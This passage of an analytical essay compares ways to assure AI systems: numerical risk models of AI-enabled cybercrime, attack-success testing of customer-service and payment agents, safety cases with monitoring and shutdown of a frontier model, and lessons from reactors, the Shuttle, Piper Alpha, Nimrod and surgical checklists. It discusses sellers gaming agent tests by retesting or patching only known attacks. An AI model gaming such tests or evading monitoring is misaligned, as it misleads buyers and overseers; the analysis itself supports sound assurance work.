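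In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It was lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they narrowed the ranges they started from, which lowered the estimates for a reason unrelated to crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right, since eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts who may understate the risk severalfold.

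In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how much extra harm would follow if anyone could use a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Their illustrative estimate is $67.9 billion a year. It is proportional to their starting estimate of what cybercrime costs the world, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval alone would put the extra harm anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year.

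They compare the result with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk. The law applies that figure to a single incident, and they use it only as a rough reference for a year's harm. Since even the low end is well above $1 billion, they claim with some confidence that the harm from unrestricted public access would exceed it. But they chose most of the other inputs themselves, and their total leaves out any benefit to defenders. The low end would fall below $1 billion if the other inputs were too high by a combined factor of more than 14. That is possible, since SaferAI's plausible range for the number of ransomware groups alone spans a factor of 40.

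The model is less useful for deciding how much to restrict access, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed cost of cybercrime. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. That target becomes about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) avoid this apparent precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Their assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and trace how each could harm society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. When nobody knows the inputs well, a band conveys the uncertainty better than a figure such as $67.9 billion. But the uncertainty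 still grows when bands are multiplied. If an analyst knows three factors only to within a factor of ten each, their product could span a factor of 1,000.

Other researchers skip the chain and ask experts about the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, looks narrow because it describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion. Asking ten times as many experts would narrow it further even if their estimates were wrong.

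### What the numbers let people do

Advocates' main practical argument is that numbers make comparison possible. In August 2026, Snyk's scores ranged from 83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 316 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 where lower scores mean less risk. Buyers still need to know what the score combines. Terra scored 152 as a chatbot, 100 as a coding agent, 91 as an HR agent and 108 as a personal assistant. All four are higher than its overall 83 because Snyk bases the overall score on types of failure rather than an average of the four uses. For someone buying a chatbot, the 152 is more relevant. Comparing success rates from different tests can also mislead.

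Repeated measurement can also reveal when an update has made a system worse. A new version of the underlying model could be easier to fool even if all the controls on the retailer's agent stayed in place. If the assessor ran another 1,000 attacks and 30 succeeded where 3 had before, the retailer would know that something had changed. A smaller decline is easy to miss. If 9 attacks succeeded instead of 30, the measured rate would still have tripled, but a split at least as uneven as 3 and 9 would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the agent had not changed.

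The bank can also use estimates to work out what a safeguard is worth. Suppose it can either buy a filter that cuts the attack success rate from 0.5% to 0.1% or have staff check changed payment details, which would halve the share of successful attacks that cause a loss. The filter would save $80,000 a month and the checks $50,000. If each costs $30,000 a month, either is worth having on its own, but the filter is the better buy. The bank couldn't tell which to install first from a checklist that required both.

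This ranking holds even under the bank's worst uncertainty. If only 1% of successes cause a loss, the savings fall to $8,000 and $5,000. The filter still beats the checks, though neither is worth its price. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, makes the same point about AI risk models in general. Two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same intervention first. Rough estimates are therefore a better guide to where to spend money than to whether a system is safe enough.

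Advocates want numbers for that second decision too. OpenAI has a threshold for models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. SaferAI argues that companies can easily reinterpret such words when a threshold becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A limit in dollars or lives would be harder to reinterpret, but a company could still choose favourable inputs for the model that produces the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers lack specific guidance on presenting risk estimates in a way that is useful for decisions and still conveys the uncertainty.

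### Objections to multiplying the factors

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom build such models, object to the common assumption that the factors are independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security tools. If an analyst has overestimated one ability, the estimate for the other is probably too high too, so the errors add up, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the analyst gives each a 90% chance of success when the true figure is 80%. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is 35%, and the true chance is 11%.

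Analysts could model the links between factors, but they would have to estimate a correlation for each pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have 45. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and by drawing all the values in any one simulation from the same expert.

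A risk model also covers only the scenarios someone has thought of. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve fails, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues report a view from the workshop that many current risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. They also point out that most of these models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

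In the comments on SaferAI's article, a reader called Fabien questioned whether the chain is worth building. He thought experts would probably make better predictions if someone simply described the new AI system and asked them for the likely annual damage. Experts who answer that question can take into account that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that heavy losses prompt better defences, both of which a fixed multiplication leaves out.

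SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien didn't see this agreement as an advantage, arguing that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may have different scenarios in mind, and that only a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. Its researchers conceded that they hadn't compared the two methods and said they would like to use both.

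Fabien's argument is persuasive if the aim is the most accurate total. But the bank needs the breakdown, because it couldn't use a single figure for annual fraud to decide whether to buy the filter or the checks.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Advocates often cite nuclear power as proof that imperfect risk estimates improve. Before the 1970s, American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through these barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate those probabilities with fault trees and event trees.

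Critics attacked the study at once, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group still supported the method and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

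Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had found that combinations of seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its breakdown of the risk had therefore pointed to a real danger, even though its total was unreliable. This is encouraging for the present AI risk models, because the people who build them also trust their comparisons more than their totals. The NRC later set a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core of less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year.

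The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and he wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones.

Under the repeated-attempt formula, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight and 0.025% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Two or more losses in that many flights would be unremarkable at the engineers' figure, with a probability of 39%, but the probability would be about one in a million at the managers' figure.

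A number alone, then, gives little protection. The managers' estimate was about 1,000 times too low, and it made the shuttle look safe enough to fly. Unlike the managers' estimate, the engineers' estimate could be traced to evidence. Feynman described how a safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25, and how one could argue from there to perhaps 1 in 100 for a mature rocket built with special care.

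Advocates reply that critics could expose the managers' error only because the managers had given a number. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would let NASA launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Nobody could have done that calculation if the managers had only called the shuttle "acceptably safe". Similarly, the Lewis group could criticise the reactor study's data and its treatment of uncertainty because the study had set them out. A reader who doubts that 40% of ransomware groups target smaller companies can change the figure and see how the result changes.

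The reply works well where mistakes come to light quickly. A bank that expects a loss every two months will know within a year or two if its estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. But Feynman did his arithmetic after seven people had died, though the flaw in the managers' figure had been just as visible beforehand. Some AI risk models describe catastrophes that haven't happened and that the models are meant to help prevent, so, as Jackson and colleagues note, nobody can check those estimates against outcomes. Critics can still challenge the assumptions behind such an estimate, but they won't have the kind of record that settled the argument about the Shuttle.

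## The case for a verdict argued from estimates

NASA's managers had a figure for the Shuttle's risk but no argument from the evidence to support it. The third group in the debate about AI assurance, which favours safety cases, thinks such an argument matters most. It would keep the yes-or-no decision but require anyone seeking approval to state the claim that would justify it, and to argue for that claim from test results, risk estimates and facts about controls.

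In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) expect a safety case to support judgements about both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A seller might claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 200 succeeds, meaning that it expects to be wrong about one such claim in twenty. It could make the stronger claim that no attack will ever succeed, but nobody should have much confidence in that.

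### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer will approve its customer-service agent only if it believes fraudulent refunds through the agent will cost less than £10,000 a year. The seller splits this claim into two smaller ones.

The first is that ordinary attacks will cost about £5,000 a year at most. The evidence is the test of 1,000 attacks, which gave an interval for the success rate with an upper end of 0.87%. The seller rounds this up to 1%. With 10,000 attacks a year and a loss of £50 for each success, the annual cost is £5,000.

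The second claim is about an attacker who finds a trick that works every time. The payment system stops the agent's refunds at £500 a day, so if staff notice within a week, the trick costs at most £3,500. The evidence is a test of the daily stop and a drill in which staff found some planted refunds after four days. The losses in the two claims add up to £8,500, which is under the limit.

The retailer's security team then points out that the argument assumes only one such trick a year. Three would bring the total to £15,500. The seller has to respond to a doubt like this, called a defeater, by producing evidence against it, changing the system, weakening the claim, or asking the retailer to accept the remaining risk. Here a small change to the system is enough. With a daily stop of £200, three tricks would cost £4,200 and the total would be £9,200.

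A checklist would have shown that a daily stop exists, and the attack test would have produced a figure of 0.3%. The retailer could not have learned from either result that £500 a day was too high.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that defeaters can attack different parts of a case. News that another shop had lost £30,000 through the same agent would count against the claim itself. Someone might question the evidence, perhaps because the judge missed some successful attacks. Or they might accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim, because real fraudsters don't attack the way the testers did.

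### Piper Alpha and the move from rules to goals

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, but their best-known legal use followed the fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on the platform, and 167 men died. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces the explosion to poor communication between shifts, which let workers use equipment that was still under maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into shared pipelines, which fed the fire.

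Britain already had detailed rules for platforms. Officials had taken from 1972 to 1980 to write them. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest platforms were already producing oil. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that such rules encouraged companies to comply with the text instead of assessing the dangers of their own platforms. The rules also dealt badly with risks that arise when components interact, as happened on Piper Alpha. Cullen also found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

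Cullen recommended replacing most of the rules with goals. Under regulations made in 1992, each operator had to write a safety case identifying the hazards that could cause a major accident and showing that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Cullen expected operators to support this argument with numerical risk estimates where necessary. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then accepted or rejected the safety case, and the operator could not run the platform until HSE accepted it.

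HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives early results for 13 installations. According to the safety cases, expected deaths across all 13 were 4 a year before remedial work and 1.19 after. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. HSE warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, because companies had been making other changes since the fire. The figures are the operators' own estimates, not counts of deaths. They are decent evidence that operators found serious risks and planned to reduce them, but weaker evidence that the risks fell by 70%.

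### How engineers combine numbers with lists

A regulator that sets goals still has to decide how much evidence is enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, addresses this with safety integrity levels (SILs), numbered from 1 to 4. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, explains that each level has a target failure measure. For a system that rarely has to act, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, the chance of failing when needed must be between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1. Each higher level makes the range ten times stricter, so at SIL 3 it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

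Meeting the number isn't enough to earn the level. ABB, which sells such systems, tells customers that they also need evidence about the system's architecture, such as whether a second sensor takes over when one breaks, and about how well the development process keeps out design errors. For software, the standard has tables of techniques for each level, and IEC (2010) gives worked examples of applying them at levels 2 and 3.

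The standard lists techniques for software because engineers can't look up its failure rate as they can a sensor's. Sensors wear out, and manufacturers can measure how quickly. A programming mistake is in every copy from the start and has no effect until the right conditions occur. The lists include more demanding techniques at higher levels, but how much a given technique lowers the failure rate is largely a matter of expert judgement.

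Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to build what the safety requirements called for. The accidents have come from mistakes in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Aviation's record therefore suggests that a list of techniques can give good assurance that a system meets its requirements, but someone still has to argue that the requirements cover the real dangers.

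Barrett and colleagues point out that no standard of this kind exists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. The assurance techniques are also weaker. Nobody understands in detail how a large model works, and Bloomfield and Rushby say attack testing and similar methods therefore give very low confidence. They recommend adding a simpler, better-understood check outside the model, like the retailer's refund cap.

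### What a pass mark does to an estimate

Someone eventually has to turn the estimate into a verdict, and the usual way is to set a pass mark. Suppose the retailer makes 300 attacks on an agent and approves it if at most 2 succeed. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the agent's chance of passing is the chance of 0, 1 or 2 successes:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸.

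The 44,850 is the number of ways to choose 2 attacks from 300. For an agent with a true rate of 1%, the three terms are about 5%, 15% and 22%, which add up to 42%.

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 81% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 2% | 6% |

If the retailer will tolerate a true rate of up to 0.5%, the agent with a rate of 1% is at twice the limit but has a 42% chance of a false pass. The agent with a rate of 0.2% is well within the limit and has a 2% chance of a false fail. That chance is higher for acceptable agents closer to the limit, reaching about 12% at a true rate of 0.4%.

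A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but produces more false fails. If the retailer allows no successful attacks, the 1% agent passes only 5% of the time, but the 0.2% agent fails 45% of the time. Only a larger test makes both errors rarer. With 3,000 attacks and a limit of 20 successes, the 1% agent passes less than 4% of the time and the 0.2% agent almost never fails.

How much a buyer can trust a pass also depends on which agents take the test. If 100 agents took the original test, half with a true rate of 0.2% and half with 1%, about 49 of the good ones and 21 of the bad ones would pass. So 30% of the approved agents would have twice the tolerated rate.

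The verdict can also exaggerate differences. If two sellers submit identical copies of the 1% agent, there is a 49% chance that one passes and the other fails. Suppose 2 attacks succeed on one copy and 3 on the other. The 95% intervals are about 0.1% to 2.4% and 0.2% to 2.9%, so a buyer who saw them would have almost no reason to prefer either copy. But a buyer who sees only the verdicts would think one agent was safe and the other wasn't.

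Sellers can make this worse by tuning to the test, most simply by retaking it. An agent with a true rate of 1% has an 81% chance of passing at least once in three tries, even if the assessor writes new attacks each time. If the assessor reuses the 300 attacks, the seller can pass by blocking only the few that worked. A retailer can guard against both by using new attacks and asking for the results of every test, including the failed ones.

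The same problem arises when testers convert a score into a level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes one method. Testers give a model tasks of increasing difficulty, several times each, and plot its success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a threshold they chose beforehand, such as 10%. Suppose a model does well up to difficulty 3, fails everything at difficulty 5, and gets 25 attempts at difficulty 4. It reaches level 4 if it succeeds 3 times (12%) but stays at level 3 if it succeeds twice (8%). Irregular concedes that the method loses information but says that decision-makers often need a single number.

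Supporters of safety cases can reasonably answer these objections by reporting the estimate alongside the verdict and matching the strictness of the rule to the harm a mistake could do. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the organisation could recover. A retailer that loses at most £500 a day and can switch the agent off within the hour could tolerate quite a few false passes, but a bank whose agent can redirect $200,000 payments probably couldn't.

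### Putting a number on confidence

In a safety case, the attack test supports only one part of the argument, and the assessor has to decide how much to believe the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby's deliberately sceptical method, Assurance 2.0, requires the smaller claims at each step to guarantee the larger one. Assessors ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the case isn't finished until someone has refuted each one or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. They calculate the probability that the main claim is true only after these checks.

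Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case about criminals using a frontier model for cyberattacks. The main claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more days, and the model will be offline one day after that. The argument assumes that no time passes between these stages.

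Each of the three smaller claims needs two probabilities, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for an assumption behind the evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The assumption about delays needs a seventh probability. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting these figures from a panel of language models acting as experts, because other people could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. That would make the figures easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. For instance, SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave much lower estimates than human experts did.

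The worked example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses invented probabilities. If the seven parts are independent, the confidence in the seven-day claim is their product:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. A part with a probability of 0.6 contributes a doubt of 0.4, and so on, for a total of 1.5. Subtracting this from 1 gives −0.5, which the assessor treats as zero. This minimum holds even if the parts depend on one another, but a minimum of zero is uninformative.

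To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, under either method. A complete safety case has many more parts. With 70 parts, the assessor would need more than 99.9% confidence in each.

Some of these probabilities are very hard to estimate. The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for a type of attack that doesn't exist yet. But if the assessor doubts that monitoring would catch such an attack, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the remaining risk, which means estimating how likely and how harmful the unknown attack would be.

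The arithmetic also causes problems. As in risk models, the parts may not be independent, since the same team and budget might support both monitoring and shutdown. Adding a step also lowers the total, even when the step makes the argument more careful, so a thorough case can score worse than a sloppy one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to correct for this, but the adjustment is another subjective judgement.

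Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the final probability is useful mainly for comparisons. In their example, settling a doubt about monitoring would raise the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Settling a doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure would raise overall confidence only to 0.20. The developer should therefore probably work on monitoring first, even if nobody believes the 0.17. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

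The approval decision therefore can't come straight from the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead have the evaluator sign a statement explaining why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts the evaluator explored, and what evidence would prove the claim wrong. The statement is a human judgement, but others can challenge it point by point.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The official review of 2009, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

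Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. His review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, describes how the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or lacked proper mitigation. Nobody at the base that flew the Nimrods had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

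This is a problem for the third group, because one of the main complaints about checklists is that people can complete them without thinking about the danger, and the Nimrod team completed a safety case in the same way. Haddon-Cave also found a dozen common faults in military safety cases, and Cullen had heard similar complaints at an inquiry into a rail crash. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes offshore safety cases of more than 800 pages and a growing perception that companies treat the regulations as boxes to tick.

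Defenders, including Haddon-Cave, reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of a good method. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable", and his review concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended that the military keep safety cases but shorten them, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The military still uses safety cases, and its manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, teaches authors about the mistakes in the Nimrod case.

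The reply is only partly convincing, because a method that people often carry out badly needs a safeguard. Assurance 2.0 offers one by requiring a search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues go further and recommend reviewers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. An outside reviewer of the Nimrod case might well have asked why so many risks were still open. But a reviewer needs time, expertise and access to the evidence, and the organisation has to be willing to hear a negative verdict.

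There is little evidence on how often safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), who research the method, describe the evidence as poor. They found almost no serious research into whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. They add that this doesn't show safety cases fail, since most safety activities are just as hard to evaluate. They want studies comparing safety cases with rival approaches, including strict compliance with detailed standards.

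## Whether passing a checklist means less harm

The best evidence on whether checklists reduce harm comes from medicine, because hospitals already count deaths and infections. Surgical teams read their checklist aloud during each operation as a reminder, whereas AI auditors use a checklist such as AISVS afterward to judge other people's work. But a surgical checklist also serves as an audit when a government makes hospitals report how often they complete it, and the best-known study of such a requirement had a disappointing result.

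### Catheter infections in Michigan

Intensive care patients often have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that enter the blood through the catheter can cause a fatal infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a project to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff were supposed to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

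Before the project, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Within three months the median was zero, so at least half the units recorded no infections in a quarter. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated the fall at 66%.

The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project. But the fall was even larger, at 85%, among the 53 units with continuous data. The infection counts came from specialists who didn't work for the units, which makes flattering figures less likely.

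The checklist was one part of the intervention. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the project, put the supplies on a single cart, and had staff stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Teams received their own infection figures every month. The organisers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the request 64% had it on their carts. Pronovost and colleagues didn't measure how often staff followed the five practices, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the list.

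### Three studies of the surgical checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and each time checks points aloud, such as the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether all the sponges are accounted for. The researchers compared patients treated before and after each hospital introduced the list.

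From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

In a third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the list to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one at a time and in random order. In this design, called a stepped wedge, the specialties still waiting for the list serve as the comparison group.

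| Study | Number studied | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 7,688 patients | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 215,711 operations | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 4,475 operations | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9%, 11.5% |

The studies defined complications differently, so only the changes are comparable. "Not significant" means chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

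The list may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* gives a 95% interval from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That excludes a fall close to the halving in the eight hospitals, but a smaller benefit would still matter. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months.

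Urbach and colleagues add that none of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths. This is weaker evidence against the checklist than it sounds, because the average hospital did about 1,080 operations in the first period and would have had about eight deaths. Even if the checklist had halved that number, the fall would not have been statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

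One explanation is that the first studies overestimated the benefit. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. People may also work more carefully when they know somebody is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but teams without an observer still knew about the study.

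The figures for individual hospitals give only some support to the idea that the checklist reduced harm. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so it is fairly clear how the checklist could have helped. But at one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. Either the checklist helped in a way the researchers couldn't measure, such as through the team briefings, or the drop had little to do with it.

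A pass-fail summary can also hide improvement. The first of those hospitals had the largest fall in complications, yet its score for completing all six steps was 0% both before and after it introduced the list, because staff never recorded a proper check of the patient's airway in the second period.

Urbach and colleagues also note that surgical teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. A study that counts only operations with a completed list will make the list look better than it is. This criticism doesn't obviously apply to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled patients consecutively. It does apply to the main Norwegian figures, but Haugen and colleagues also report the result for all operations after the list was introduced, including 820 where teams used only part of it or none. Across all these operations, complications fell by 7.5 percentage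 points, compared with 8.4 where teams completed the list.

The Norwegian trial is probably the best evidence of the three that the list itself prevents complications, but it randomised only five specialties, and orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the first group and 55% of the second. The benefit was still substantial after adjustment for this difference.

Defenders of the list blame the way Ontario introduced it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, wrote in an editorial quoted by The Incidental Economist that "gaming is universal" and that Ontario's teams had probably not used the list. If hospitals have to report completed lists, someone will tick every box whether or not the team used the list. In early 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the list in 99% or 100% of operations. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists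 in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) raises similar doubts about Colorado, where hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice but a statewide survey found that teams used it inconsistently.

Leape's explanation would require a lot of false reporting. If using the list properly halves deaths and ticking the boxes without using it does nothing, the fall of about 8% in Ontario implies that teams used the list properly in only about one operation in six. Even a 20% fall, the most favourable end of the interval, implies proper use in only two operations in five. That much false reporting is possible, but it seems more likely that teams used the list less than they reported and that the true benefit is also smaller than a halving.

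Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the list, wrote a guest post for The Incidental Economist, *When checklists work and when they don’t*, in which he compared the Ontario study to a drug trial where nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, he also objected that the study may have had too few operations, that the cases may not have been complex enough, and that three months may have been too short. These are fair criticisms of the study as a test of the list, but it is a better test of the government's policy, since a government can require a report much more easily than it can make surgeons pay attention.

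Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. PSNet, a US government patient safety site, suggests that checklists may not help when complications are already rare enough. Many items on the list, such as marking the site of the operation, had long been routine in Canada.

### What happened when England copied Michigan

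England tried to repeat the Michigan project in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that the English units ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. But the units joined the project in stages, and those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already in it. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the project didn't target, also fell at the same rate. A simple before-and-after study would have led researchers to credit the project with an improvement that was happening anyway.

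Michigan's success may still have been real. The English project had less to add because the five practices had been government policy since 2007. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the existing trend.

The researchers watched staff at work for about 910 hours. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practice, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the project as another order from the government, and some feared that officials would use the data to shame them. Michigan's hospitals had volunteered, and their chief executives had to commit in writing, as Leape explains in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015).

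Mandated checklists don't always fail, though. Scotland introduced the surgical checklist nationally, and a study described in the systematic review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* associated it with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, as in the Michigan study.

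A buyer of an AI system is in a similar position to a patient in Ontario. The buyer can see that the seller reported meeting the requirements, and perhaps that an auditor agreed, but not how seriously the seller's staff took those requirements. If nearly every seller passes, as nearly every Ontario hospital did, the buyer can't use a pass to choose between them.

### Security certificates and who gets them

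Security certification seems closer to AI assurance than surgery does, because it also involves attackers. For example, Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies basic technical controls such as firewalls and prompt software updates. An insurer could compare how often certified and uncertified firms make claims. But firms usually choose whether to get certified, and those that do may have been safer to begin with.

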